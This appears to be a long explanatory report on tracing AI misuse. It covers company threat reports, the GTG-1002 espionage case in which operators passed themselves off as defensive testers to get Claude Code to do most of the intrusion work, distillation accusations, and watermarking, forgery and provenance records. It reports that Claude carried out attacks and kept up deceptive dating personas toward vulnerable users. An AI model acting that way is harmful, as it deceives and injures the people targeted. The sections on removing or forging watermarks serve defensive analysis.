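In mid-October 2025, a user asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. At the end of the month, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. The report listed hashtags the operators had launched. OpenAI found one of them, an unusual Japanese phrase, on X, Pixiv and Blogspot from late October onwards.

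Someone who only watched the campaign could have copied the hashtag into a report, but it is harder to explain how an observer could have set out most of the campaign's themes two weeks earlier. The refused request is therefore probably the best evidence that the user was involved. Other matches are weaker. For example, the user described spreading a fake obituary of a dissident, and OpenAI found evidence of such a campaign in 2023, but anyone could have read about it in a Voice of America report that year.

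OpenAI relied partly on earlier work by others to link the user to an institution. The user described a website about dissidents that matched one OpenAI had already connected to Spamouflage, a long-running propaganda network that Meta had attributed in 2023 to people associated with Chinese law enforcement. The user claimed that 300 operators worked in one province and that the unit had made over 50,000 posts on Western platforms. OpenAI conceded that it could not prove or disprove all of this. The user also admitted that fewer than 150 of those posts had received more than 300 shares or comments, which is more believable because it is unflattering.

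### The disputed attribution of GTG-1002

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published in November, made a much bolder attribution. It described an operation that the company had detected in mid-September and labelled GTG-1002. The operators used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. The operators had told Claude that they worked for security firms and were conducting defensive tests. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

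Anthropic attributed the attack to a Chinese state-sponsored group and, in a shorter announcement, gave its confidence as "high". It explained at length how the attack worked, and cited the rate of requests as proof that software was doing most of it. But it published no evidence in either document of how it had identified the group. A day later it corrected the announcement, which had claimed thousands of requests per second when the true peak was thousands of requests in total, often several per second. The error wasn't about who was responsible, but outsiders had no data that would have let them catch it.

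*The Stack* quoted a security consultant who complained that Anthropic had not given defenders any indicators of compromise "or attribution hint". Indicators of compromise are traces, such as server addresses and file fingerprints, that other organisations can look for on their own networks. *The Stack* contrasted Anthropic's report with one from October by the security firm Volexity, which included them. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, an academic commentary, made the same complaint. Indicators mainly help other victims, but security firms can also use them to test an attribution. A firm that has seen the same server in an earlier campaign can confirm or dispute the connection.

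Other objections are weaker. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of using dubious studies to get open models regulated out of existence. His accusation is about Anthropic's motive, and he worked for a company that had released such models. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Unveils AI-Driven Online Espionage Plot, But Meta's AI Expert Disagrees* reports that someone also gave the report to Claude, which found no evidence in it for the attribution. Claude was right about the document, but it had not seen Anthropic's case files. Washington Examiner's *State-sponsored Chinese hackers used American AI technology to carry out cybercrimes* reports that China's foreign ministry objected that Anthropic had made the accusation without evidence. The ministry would probably have denied the accusation whether or not it was true.

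Jacob Klein of Anthropic came closest to replying when he gave CyberScoop some of the missing reasons for the attribution. The group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored hackers, and its targets suited the aims of China's Ministry of State Security. The operators mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday. Anthropic had further evidence that it did not disclose.

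Of these reasons, the overlap in infrastructure is potentially the strongest, since attackers seldom share servers with strangers, but outsiders can't assess it without the details. The holiday points to China more specifically than the working hours do, because other countries share China's time zone but not its whole calendar. But a private Chinese company would also close on that day, so the holiday suggests where the operators worked, not whether the state employed them. MITRE, which maintains the catalogue of attack techniques described earlier, lists GTG-1002 as a "likely China nexus" actor, which is a more careful description of what outsiders know.

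Anthropic's claim that the attack was largely autonomous is separate from its attribution. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) reports that outside researchers were much more measured about its significance. The attribution could be correct even if they are right.

### What Anthropic published in September 2026

Ten months later, Anthropic disclosed more. For many cases in its September report, it listed indicators that others could search for, and for influence operations it explained how it had found the activity and who had helped. The table compares the published evidence and remaining doubts across cases.

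| Operation | Attributed to | Main published evidence | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage against Ukraine and European governments | An actor that public reporting links to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state hacking group | A Russian-speaking operator, methods, targets | Anthropic gives no level of confidence |
| Three Iranian propaganda projects | Three named state institutions | Users named their employers; branded documents; public sources confirmed their roles | Whether users were staff or worked on the institutions' behalf |
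| Campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood | Officials of the United Arab Emirates, with high confidence | A standing instruction file named senior officials as recipients | Whether the material reached its intended audiences |
| Recruitment of sources on Uyghur fighters in Syria | An operator aligned with the Chinese government | Work in Chinese; targets that fit state security priorities | Contractor or state agency (a contractor, with low confidence) |
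| About 70 fake news sites | LKM Company | Domains, hosting, simultaneous articles | Which clients paid |
| Fake news favouring Bangladesh's Awami League | One person in Gaibandha District | Custom software; the user's own description of the output as fake | No proof that the party directed or paid for it |
| Political posts in Kenya | An unidentified local operator | A tip from OpenAI; one template reused for politics and shop advertising | The operator's name and sponsor |

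Most of the doubts are about who sponsored the activity, because contracts and bank transfers usually don't appear in the chat. The Emirati case has the widest gap between stated confidence and published evidence. A consultant hoping to win government work could also name officials as a file's intended recipients. Anthropic may have better evidence than it released, but readers have to take its "high" confidence on trust.

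Investigators can identify the people behind an account without learning whom they work for. In a case from Changsha, China, Anthropic identified two members of a hacking group as undergraduates, one of whom was interviewing for an offensive hacking role at a Chinese security company. The group scouted foreign government networks, which looks like work for a state, but its hands-on break-ins were all against Chinese victims. Anthropic calls the activity espionage but names no client. Students building a portfolio or freelancers looking for buyers might behave in much the same way.

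### Accusations against rival laboratories

Anthropic's most confident attributions concern other AI companies, which it accuses of distilling Claude. Distillation means training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. Developers routinely do this with their own models, but Anthropic forbids others to do it covertly with Claude. Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026). By September it had accused seven Chinese laboratories. It attributed 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone.

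Purpose is easier to establish here than in most misuse because of the scale of the requests. A single request for careful data analysis looks harmless, but tens of thousands of near-copies from hundreds of coordinated accounts look like an attempt to build training data.

Anthropic identified the laboratories from network addresses, infrastructure and request metadata, the technical details that accompany each prompt. In Moonshot's case, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. MiniMax's campaign matched its product roadmap, and when Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. This evidence is stronger than the published case against GTG-1002, although Anthropic again did not publish the underlying records.

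The laboratories reached Claude through commercial resellers, which makes attribution harder. Some accounts that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so an account's place in a reseller's network isn't enough to identify the laboratory behind a request. SenseTime had bought recorded conversations from data vendors, which shows that a company can train on Claude's answers without sending a prompt.

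According to Anthropic, Moonshot secretly forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days and presented the answers as its own model's. One request came from a user, probably connected to the Chinese military, who was analysing surveillance footage of one person. Anthropic's logs recorded that request accurately, but an investigator who did not know about the forwarding would have drawn the wrong conclusion about who was misusing Claude.

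Anthropic also has an interest in these findings because it competes with the companies it accuses and used the February announcement to argue for export controls on chips. Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) accordingly presents the purpose of Alibaba's campaign as an allegation. Google (2026) described the same kind of activity without accusing a particular company or country, reporting frequent attempts by "private sector entities all over the world" to extract its models' capabilities.

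### Evidence from the victim's side

Google owns Mandiant, which investigates break-ins for clients, and so has a source of evidence that OpenAI and Anthropic mostly lack. The May 2026 edition of *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), a series by Google's threat intelligence group, bases its findings on Mandiant's work, how people used Google's Gemini models, and the company's own research. Mandiant's analysts can examine the servers an intruder attacked. If the intruder also used Gemini, Google can in principle compare the prompts with the damage.

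Google's September and November editions cover misuse of Gemini and of other companies' tools. When an intruder uses another company's tool, Google may have the intruder's files but not the prompts, so it has to infer how the intruder used the model. Volexity faced this problem in October 2025, after following a hacking group's campaigns from outside. It concluded with high confidence that the group used language models, based on the group's pace, the variety of its campaigns and some nonsensical decisions, but stressed that no single clue could prove this. Anthropic had the reverse problem with GTG-1002, because it knew which model the attackers had used but had to work out who they were.

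By November 2026 Google was describing a shift from simple prompting to autonomous frameworks in which several agents work together. This undermines the old practice of treating a skilful attack as a sign of a well-funded state. *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026) reported the trend from Google's September edition, and Anthropic wrote the same month that sophistication no longer reliably indicated who was behind an operation. Investigators therefore have to rely more on the attackers' targets, infrastructure and mistakes.

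### How far to trust a threat report

The companies investigate their own platforms and choose which cases to publish. Anthropic warns that its September cases "aren't typical misuse". The published cases probably also overrepresent careless operators, since a user who names an employer is far easier to identify than one who does not. The 832 banned accounts discussed earlier are also a selective sample, since they include only accounts that Anthropic's automated safeguards and investigators found.

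Commercial motives affect how companies present their findings. Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026) announced the November findings alongside a Google security product that uses Gemini, and Kidwai (2026), in *Google Issues Ominous Warning*, put the company's slogan in a news headline. But companies also disclose embarrassing facts, so the reports are not simply advertising. Anthropic admitted that Claude had played its role in a deceptive dating service in effectively every conversation the company sampled, even when users mentioned serious illness.

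That dating service also shows that one developer may see only a small part of an operation. Claude played more than 4,700 invented people over two weeks. A model from another provider suggested replies to paid human workers, and a third model edited the profile pictures. Each exchange with Claude looked like ordinary companionship role-play, with no sign of the payments or the deception.

Readers can check some of what the companies publish by looking up a domain or searching for a hashtag, and OpenAI includes screenshots of many posts. But they can't confirm that a banned account wrote a particular post, because the company keeps the prompts and connection records private and may eventually delete them. There are good reasons for this secrecy, including protecting the privacy of other people in the chats and not teaching operators what gave them away. But it means outsiders can't always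 tell a well-founded attribution from a weak one.

### Tips, shared evidence and outside confirmation

Companies partly make up for their limited view by helping each other. A lead from Meta prompted OpenAI to investigate an account used to write articles about African politics, many of which appeared under the name of an academic, Dr Manuel Godsin. OpenAI could see instructions in Russian that the user attributed to a manager. Facebook's records showed that some of the people running the pages that posted the content were in Russia and Ukraine. OpenAI then searched Norwegian research and library records for Godsin, which any reader can also do, and found nothing. His photograph matched that of a law student in St Petersburg.

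Sharing information also helps when a banned user moves elsewhere. OpenAI told Anthropic about a user who kept returning to its platform. The tip led Anthropic to the Kenyan posts, but neither the tip nor Anthropic's own inquiry produced a name. After investigating the dating service, Anthropic sent details to Apple, Google and the developers of the other models involved.

A tip can also mislead. An investigator who begins with a suspect may read ambiguous evidence as confirmation, and when two companies repeat the same original claim, they can be mistaken for independent sources. Lin's radars corroborated one another only because they worked independently. Anthropic writes that its view of the hackers targeting Ukraine is consistent with public reporting. That agreement is stronger evidence if its analysts reached their view before reading the reporting.

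Some confirmation comes from outside the industry. The research project All Eyes on Wagner tipped off Anthropic about a Russian propaganda operation at a radio station in the Central African Republic and independently confirmed the identities of the people involved. In another case, Anthropic banned an account that was building a surveillance platform, apparently for a company called S2T. The platform resembled one in an S2T brochure that the journalism network Forbidden Stories had found in leaked Colombian military files in 2023. The brochure supports the link to S2T but doesn't show who was going to buy this version. In one of OpenAI's fraud cases, in which scammers posed as lawyers, the FBI and at least one impersonated law firm had issued their own warnings. Those warnings confirm the fraud but don't show who was behind the ChatGPT accounts.

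All these exchanges depend on a company having a record of the prompts. The user whom OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement claimed that teams in one province had experimented with DeepSeek and Qwen models on their own computers. OpenAI could not confirm this, and no other developer would have had logs to base a tip on.

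## Can an output be traced to the model that produced it?

When nobody knows which company's logs to search, or the logs no longer exist, the output may be the only evidence of which model produced it. A developer can prepare for this by watermarking everything its model generates. Without a watermark, investigators have to infer the model from the style of the output, which is much less reliable.

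### How a secret key tilts the choice of words

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, typically 50,000 or more, and software draws one at random according to those probabilities. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and". The next word is unlikely to be "sugary" but could well be "overcast" or "grey", and the choice between those two rarely matters. A developer can use a secret key to influence many such choices. Readers don't notice, but someone with the key can later check whether the choices fit it.

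*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes a simple watermarking scheme. Before the model generates each token, the software combines the previous token with a key and uses the result to divide the vocabulary into a "green" list of favoured tokens and a "red" list. The division looks random, but anyone with the key can reproduce it.

In the strict version of the scheme, the model may use only green tokens. This causes errors when the only right token is on the red list. For instance, "Obama" almost always follows "Barack" but may be red. The softer version adds a fixed amount, δ, to the score of every green token before the software converts scores into probabilities, which multiplies the token's weight by e^δ.

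With δ = 2, the multiplier is about 7.4. Suppose that "overcast" and "grey" are equally likely and only "overcast" is green. Its probability rises from 50 per cent to 7.4 ÷ (7.4 + 1), or 88 per cent. If "Obama" is red and starts at 99 per cent, it still has a 93 per cent chance even if all its rivals are green. The watermark therefore builds up almost entirely where the model has several plausible words to choose from.

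### Counting the favoured tokens

The detector needs the key but not the model. It works through a text, reconstructs the green list at each position and counts how many tokens are on it. If G is the number of green tokens, T the length of the text in tokens, and γ the share of green tokens expected in text written without the key, then:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

The numerator is the surplus of green tokens, and the denominator is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the count varies by chance. If γ = 0.5, a writer without the key would use about 100 green tokens in a 200-token text, with a standard deviation of 7.1. A text with 130 green tokens therefore has z = 30 ÷ 7.1, or about 4.2. A 20-token text with 13 green tokens has the same green share, 65 per cent, but its surplus is 3 and its standard deviation is 2.2, so z is only about 1.3. About 13 per cent of 20-token human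 texts would have at least 13 green tokens by chance, while fewer than 2 in 100,000 human texts of 200 tokens would have at least 130.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest treating a text as watermarked when its z-score is above 4, which happens by chance in about 3 human texts out of 100,000. At that rate, a detector run on ten million human texts would wrongly flag about 300 of them, and it could not distinguish these from real detections.

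The calculation also assumes that each token is independent evidence. If a person repeats a phrase that happens to contain green tokens, the calculation counts the same coincidence each time and z rises. Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend counting each repeated sequence only once.

They tested the soft version on 500 passages of about 200 tokens from a small open-weight model. The passages contained about 160 green tokens on average instead of the 100 expected by chance, and the detector caught 98.4 per cent of them. Most of those it missed were highly predictable, such as passages the model had memorised from human writing. All the passages were complete, unedited outputs, the easiest case for a detector.

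### From green lists to tournaments

The green-list scheme slightly changes how a model writes, because it favours some words more than the model would. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (2024), by Dathathri, See and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, describes SynthID-Text, a method that largely avoids this.

The watermarking software chooses each token by a knockout tournament. It combines the key with the last four tokens to produce several scoring functions, each of which gives every token in the vocabulary a 0 or a 1. Then it draws candidates from the model's probabilities, so a likely token can appear several times. With three scoring functions there are eight candidates. The software compares them in pairs under the first function and keeps the higher scorer from each pair, breaking ties at random. It compares the four winners under the second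 function and the last two under the third. The final winner becomes the next token.

A single round with two candidates shows why this preserves the model's word probabilities on average. Suppose the model gives "grey" a 90 per cent chance and "overcast" 10 per cent. If the key scores "grey" higher, "grey" wins unless both candidates are "overcast", so its chance is 99 per cent. If the key scores "overcast" higher, "grey" wins only when both candidates are "grey", so its chance is 81 per cent. If the scores tie, its chance stays at 90 per cent. Each word is equally likely to score higher, so the average is still 90 per cent. Under the green-list scheme with δ = 2, the average would fall to about 83 per cent.

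The detector tests a text by recomputing the scores of the text's tokens and averaging them over all the rounds. The average is about 0.5 for ordinary text and somewhat higher for watermarked text.

In an experiment reported in *Nature* in 2024, Google sent a random share of real Gemini queries to a watermarked model and an equal number to an unmarked one. Across about 20 million responses, the rate of thumbs-up ratings differed by 0.01 per cent and the rate of thumbs-down ratings by 0.02 per cent, both well within the range expected by chance. This is good evidence that watermarking did not make the answers worse, but the experiment did not measure how often a detector would recognise an answer after somebody had copied, shortened and posted it.

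SynthID-Text is now one of the main methods in commercial use. Google marks most of the text its models generate, according to the Australian Computer Society. Anthropic chose a version of SynthID-Text to comply with new EU rules on marking AI content. Its *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists text watermarks for 19 models, from Claude Opus 3 to Claude Fable 5.2, and the company applies them worldwide.

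OpenAI introduced its own watermarking method, textGrain, in October 2026. Xiang Li, first author of the technical paper, explained it to *China Science Daily* using a sentence about the weather. If "warm" and "cold" are equally likely, one key might give "warm" a 70 per cent chance and another key 30 per cent. Averaged over all keys, the two words remain equally likely. In some older schemes, the key and the preceding words completely determine the next word, which makes repeated answers to the same question too alike. With textGrain, OpenAI can limit how much of the model's randomness the watermark uses up.

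The companies' comparisons of these methods conflict. OpenAI reported, without giving figures, that textGrain matched or exceeded the other approaches it tested, including SynthID-Text. In December, the French developer Mistral announced its own method in *Keyrings and TextOrca* and reported that it beat comparable versions of textGrain and SynthID-Text. Mistral's method detected 91 to 95 per cent of 256-token responses with a target of one false positive per 1,000 texts. Each company tested its own method against its rivals', so the ranking is uncertain.

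The figures are also hard to compare because their false positive targets differ. OpenAI's published detection rates assume a target of 1 per cent, which would mean 100,000 false positives in ten million human-written texts, compared with 10,000 at Mistral's target and 300 at the threshold Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggested. A target of 1 per cent is reasonable in an experiment, but it is a weak basis for accusing anyone, especially when few of the texts tested came from the model.

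### Images and account numbers

An image has much more room for a hidden signal than a message of a few hundred tokens, because software can make tiny changes across millions of pixels. Google's SynthID also marks images, video and audio. According to *Explaining SynthID* (Rijo, 2026), its detector is meant to recover the signal even after someone has cropped, compressed, filtered or screenshotted the file.

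Google opened its detector for such files to the public on 7 October 2026, as Kohli (2026) announced in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*. Simons (2026), in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*, reports that the detector recognises SynthID watermarks from Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA and the South Korean company Kakao. If Anna's "investment adviser" had sent her a generated portrait, she might learn more from the portrait than from the message. She would still need to interpret a positive result carefully, because the detector also covers files that people have edited with AI, and a fraudster could have used AI to retouch a real photograph.

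A watermark could in principle identify an account as well as a model. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) studies watermarks for services with many users. The simplest design gives each account its own key. Another design encodes an account number in the text, which would require 20 binary digits for a million accounts.

Either design needs longer texts. Suppose a company tests one text against the keys of a million accounts. With the threshold at z = 4, about 30 unrelated accounts would match by chance. To bring the risk of any false match back to 3 in 100,000, the company would have to raise the threshold to about 6.5. If 65 per cent of the tokens are green, a text reaches z = 4 at about 180 tokens but needs about 470 to reach 6.5, which is longer than most fraudulent messages.

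Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has adopted this idea. Anthropic states that nothing in its watermark or key could reveal the user, the organisation or the chat. OpenAI's detector reports only whether it has found an OpenAI watermark. An account number in the watermark would help investigators, but it would also let a company trace any anonymous text a customer wrote with its model, including a whistleblower's letter. It would also identify only the account, which in Anna's case is in the name of Marek's colleague.

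### Short, predictable and edited text

Detection rates for textGrain depend heavily on the length of the passage. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that for writing about psychology, the detector found the watermark in about 80 per cent of 200-token passages (roughly 150 English words) and 95 per cent of 400-token ones. A private message offering early access to a trading platform could easily be shorter than 150 words, and the detector would then miss the watermark more often.

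Detection rates were substantially lower for mathematics, because mathematical text allows less freedom in word choice. After "2 + 2 =", Claude has only one sensible way to continue, so Anthropic's watermark has no choice of words to influence. The same applies to most computer code, though comments can carry a signal. Malicious software is therefore harder to trace this way than propaganda.

Part of the problem is that most methods treat each token separately. *TTMark* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) instead watermarks neighbouring tokens in pairs. A pair can still offer a choice when one of its tokens is nearly certain. In the paper's experiments, this improved detection without making the text worse. But no method can mark a passage in which the model has no choices.

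Editing weakens a watermark because the editor chooses new words without the key. In one OpenAI test on 400-token texts, detection fell from 92 per cent to 66 per cent when synonyms replaced a tenth of the words, and to 17 per cent when they replaced a quarter. Someone tightening a press release might well change that much without meaning to hide anything. Anthropic likewise expects its watermark to survive light editing but not a complete rewrite.

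Translation can remove a watermark or create one. Translating a watermarked English text with a tool that adds no watermark replaces the original word choices, which removes the mark. But when Claude translates a text, it chooses every word of the result, so the translation carries Claude's watermark even if a person wrote the original. If Marek had used Claude to translate his message into Portuguese, the watermark would correctly link the message to the model, but an honest broker's translated offer would carry the same watermark.

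People who use AI only to polish their own writing worry about this too. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that a press office could stamp a human-drafted release with an AI signature by asking Claude to clean it up. Anthropic's fuller explanation suggests this is unlikely with simple proofreading, because a few corrections may contain too few of Claude's choices to detect. Heavy editing makes it more likely, and the detector can't distinguish the result from text Claude wrote. Li likewise told *China Science Daily* that a watermark is a lead for tracing a text but can't show how much of it a person wrote.

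Watermarks are harder to protect from deliberate removal than from accidental damage. In *Watermarks in the Sand*, Zhang and colleagues (2023) proved that no watermark is certain to survive if an attacker can judge an output's quality and alter it without spoiling it. They still think weaker watermarks are useful for keeping generated text out of the data developers use to train new models, and against people who make little effort to remove them. Marek might be one of those people, since he pastes in a text, copies the answer and moves on to the next one, and has no particular reason to care whether anyone can tell which chatbot he used.

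### Who can check

Developers keep the keys secret because anyone with a key could more easily avoid or imitate the watermark. As a result, the people who most need an answer often can't get one. OpenAI limits its text detector to approved researchers and expert organisations, citing the risk of missed watermarks and false positives. Anthropic offers its own in a private preview to groups such as regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers and independent researchers. Anna could not use either detector herself, though a journalist or a police officer might be able to use one for her.

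An investigator with access would still have to ask each company separately, because every company has its own key and often its own method. Running a text through more detectors also raises the risk of a false positive. If ten detectors each have a false positive rate of 1 per cent and make unrelated mistakes, a human text has nearly a 10 per cent chance of triggering at least one of them.

Outsiders also struggle to verify that a model is watermarked at all. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) applies a published test to a commercial Claude Fable model that Anthropic says is watermarked. The test has the model copy a sentence containing a run of digits and then choose one of four words. Since the watermark depends on the preceding tokens, changing the digits should shift the model's choices in a consistent way. Ten versions of the test showed no sign of a watermark.

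This did not show that Anthropic was wrong, because the test could miss an active watermark. On a small open-weight model, the same test detected a watermark that Desyatirikov had added himself, but it stopped working when he changed how the watermarking software treated words already in the prompt. A redesigned test then found a large shift on Claude Fable 5.1 and almost none on two other Claude models that Anthropic had not yet watermarked.

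Even that result was inconclusive under the rules Desyatirikov set in advance. Claude refused 44 per cent of the requests, and it refused some digits much more often than others, which could have distorted the outcome. An unwatermarked Qwen model also produced a shift of about the same size. Later, after Anthropic extended its watermark to the other two Claude models, one of them developed a similar shift with no refusals. Desyatirikov takes this as evidence for a real watermark but not proof. To check a company's claim about a watermarked text, a court would probably need the company to let an independent expert use its key or detector.

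A model may have produced a text even if a detector finds no watermark in it. OpenAI does not watermark ChatGPT's text by default outside the EU, and its business customers elsewhere have to switch the feature on. Suppose a detector finds 80 per cent of marked texts and wrongly flags 1 per cent of others. If the company marks all of a model's output, a negative result lowers the odds that the model wrote the text by about 80 per cent. If it marks only a quarter of the output, the same result lowers the odds by only about 20 per cent.

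Output from open-weight models is harder to trace because, as Dathathri and colleagues note, it is difficult to enforce watermarking on models that people run for themselves. If Dana's office used an open-weight model without a watermark, every company's detector would correctly find no watermark.

### Forged watermarks

Researchers have also found that people can forge a watermark, so that a text appears to come from a model that did not write it. The z-test does not protect against this, because it measures how likely a result would be if the writer knew nothing about the key. A score of 8 is too high to be due to chance, but the watermark could still be forged.

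Forgery matters less when the only purpose is to label content, because labeling does not usually involve blaming anyone. If a social media service wrongly labels a post as AI-generated, the author can object and the service can remove the label. Forgery can still do harm, for example by making a genuine leaked letter look synthetic.

When investigators use a watermark to accuse someone, forgery is much more dangerous than ordinary false positives, because a forger can choose the victim rather than implicating people at random. Someone who wanted to embarrass a developer could put its watermark on a bomb threat. If watermarks contained account numbers, a forger could incriminate a particular customer, and investigators might take the match as near-certain proof because a coincidental match would be so unlikely. The possibility of forgery also lets guilty people claim that a real watermark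 is fake.

The developer can partly check a watermark against its usage logs. If the suspect text appears there with a matching date and account, the watermark is much less likely to have been forged. If the logs for the period are complete and contain nothing similar, investigators should doubt the watermark.

### Detecting text that carries no watermark

Commercial AI-text detectors work without a key. A company trains a classifier on human and machine writing, and the classifier learns which features distinguish them. Readers already recognize some of these features. Anthropic mentions that AI models use the word "quietly" more than expected and often deny one thing in order to assert another. Such detectors are already widely used. The newsletter service Substack, for instance, has built in one from Pangram.

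A detector of this kind has the great advantage that it can examine text from models that don't watermark their output, but its accuracy varies much more. Dathathri and colleagues warn that these detectors do poorly on kinds of text and languages missing from their training data, and may wrongly flag writing by some groups, such as non-native speakers, more often. Developers also keep training models to write better, so the differences between human and machine writing may shrink, and the detectors need regular retraining.

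An average error rate is therefore a poor guide to a single case. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, a detector catches 90 per cent of AI-written essays and wrongly flags 1 per cent of essays by native speakers and 10 per cent of essays by non-native speakers. A flag would then have a likelihood ratio of 90 for a native speaker but only 9 for a non-native speaker. An investigator who used 90 for everyone would overstate the evidence against non-native speakers tenfold.

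Even a correct flag usually shows only that a machine wrote the text, not which model did. To identify the model, an investigator would need a fingerprint, meaning features of the output that distinguish one model from others. Mistral accepts that each model can have its own style but says that style is challenging to detect reliably. A deployer's hidden instructions or an update can also change it. A model trained on another's answers may pick up that model's style, which would make the many models accused of imitating Claude hard to tell apart from it.

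Fingerprints are more useful when investigators can send prompts to the model. A developer can train its model to respond in a recognisable way to secret phrases. If a competitor's service responds in the same way, the developer has evidence that the service is running a copy. Dathathri and colleagues describe the technique's main aim as finding unauthorised use of a model, not tracing text. It would not help Anna, because she has only a message and cannot prompt the model that produced it.

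A watermark might also expose the kind of secret forwarding that Anthropic accused Moonshot of. If a service passed its customers' requests to a watermarked Claude model and did not rewrite the answers, they would carry Claude's watermark, and Anthropic could detect the forwarding from the answers alone. But an investigator who found that watermark, and knew only that the customer had used Moonshot, might wrongly conclude that the customer had lied or that someone had forged the watermark.

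### When outputs cannot identify a model

Better fingerprints may not completely solve the problem. In *Can adversarial attacks by large language models be attributed?*, Cebrian and Telle (2024) examine whether outputs could identify a model even if investigators had unlimited evidence. They use a definition that the computer scientist Gold introduced in the 1960s to study language learning from examples.

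An investigator watches an endless stream of outputs in which every text the unknown model can produce eventually appears. After each output, she names a model from a list of candidates. She succeeds if, from some point on, she always names the right model. In this argument, a model is the set of texts it can produce, regardless of how likely each text is.

Some infinite lists of candidates make success impossible. In one such list, where all possible texts are numbered, model 1 can produce only text 1, model 2 only texts 1 and 2, and so on, while one further model can produce every text. If the investigator settles on the unlimited model after seeing the first 500 texts, she will be wrong if the source is model 500. If she names model 500 and moves to a larger model each time a new text appears, she will never settle when the source is the unlimited model. More evidence doesn't help, because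 she faces the same choice after 5,000 texts or 5 million.

*(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) applies the same framework to a different problem and restates Angluin's theorem, under which identification is possible exactly when each candidate has a finite set of telltale texts. Any other candidate that can produce all of those texts must also be able to produce something the first cannot. The unlimited model has no such set, because for any finite collection of its texts, some limited model can produce them all.

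A finite list of models with different ranges always meets Angluin's condition, so the impossibility result does not apply to an investigator choosing between five commercial chatbots. It applies better to open-weight models. Anyone can modify these, so the list of possible variants has no obvious end, and many variants write almost identically.

In other ways the theory makes the investigator's task easier than it really is. It assumes she has unlimited outputs from one source, while Anna has a single message. Real models can also produce almost any text with some small probability, so they differ mainly in how often they produce it, and estimating that takes many samples. Someone with thousands of posts from one propaganda network has a much better chance than Anna of identifying the model, provided that a single model wrote them all and nobody edited them heavily.

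## What do signed origin records and labelling laws add?

A developer can spare investigators some of this guesswork by attaching a signed statement of origin to each file its model produces. The main format for these records, known publicly as Content Credentials, comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. Social media services can use the records to decide which posts to label as AI-generated. China, the EU and California now require many AI companies to mark what their models generate.

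### How a record works

Suppose someone in Dana's office generates a portrait of Anna's "investment adviser" with a commercial image tool that supports C2PA. The tool first runs the image through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Changing a single pixel produces a completely different string, and finding another image with the same string is practically impossible.

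The tool then writes statements about the image, which C2PA calls assertions. They might give the tool's name and the time, and state that an AI model generated the image. The tool hashes each assertion and lists these hashes, along with the image's hash, in a document called a claim. This binds the assertions to the image, because replacing either causes a mismatch. The tool then signs the claim with its maker's secret key. A certificate from a recognised authority confirms that the matching public key belongs to that company. *Content Credentials*, C2PA's technical specification, calls the assertions, claim and signature together a manifest, which the tool usually stores inside the image file.

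Anyone who receives the file can check it. The checking software hashes the image and the assertions again and compares the results with the claim. It then uses the public key to test the signature and looks up the certificate's issuer on a list of trusted issuers. According to a C2PA (2025) white paper, there is also a trust list for services that certify the time of signing. Certificates expire, so the software uses that time to check whether this one was valid when the company used it.

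Dana's employee then crops the portrait in an editing program that also supports the standard. The program adds a second manifest, which contains a new hash, describes the crop and refers to the first manifest. A viewer could now see both steps. But when the employee uploads the portrait to a social media service, the service compresses the image and discards both manifests, so Anna receives the picture without them.

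A watermark can reconnect Anna's copy to its manifest if the image tool hid an identifier in the pixels and kept a copy of the manifest online. A detector reads the identifier and retrieves the manifest. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) recommends combining the two methods because a manifest can describe an edit precisely but is easily lost, while a watermark holds less information but is more likely to survive. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) ranks this kind of recovery among the most reliable ways to confirm a picture's origin, alongside checking a manifest that is still in the file. However, the recovered manifest describes the portrait as the tool first produced it, so its hash will not match Anna's compressed copy and it will not mention the crop. Somebody has to compare the two pictures to see what changed.

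### What a valid record proves

A valid record proves that the holder of a particular key signed it and that the signed parts of the file have not changed since, but not that the signer's statements are true. A news agency could sign a real photograph of a staged scene, and the photograph would pass every check. C2PA offers evidence only of a file's provenance, which is its history. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from authenticity, which includes whether the content truthfully represents real events.

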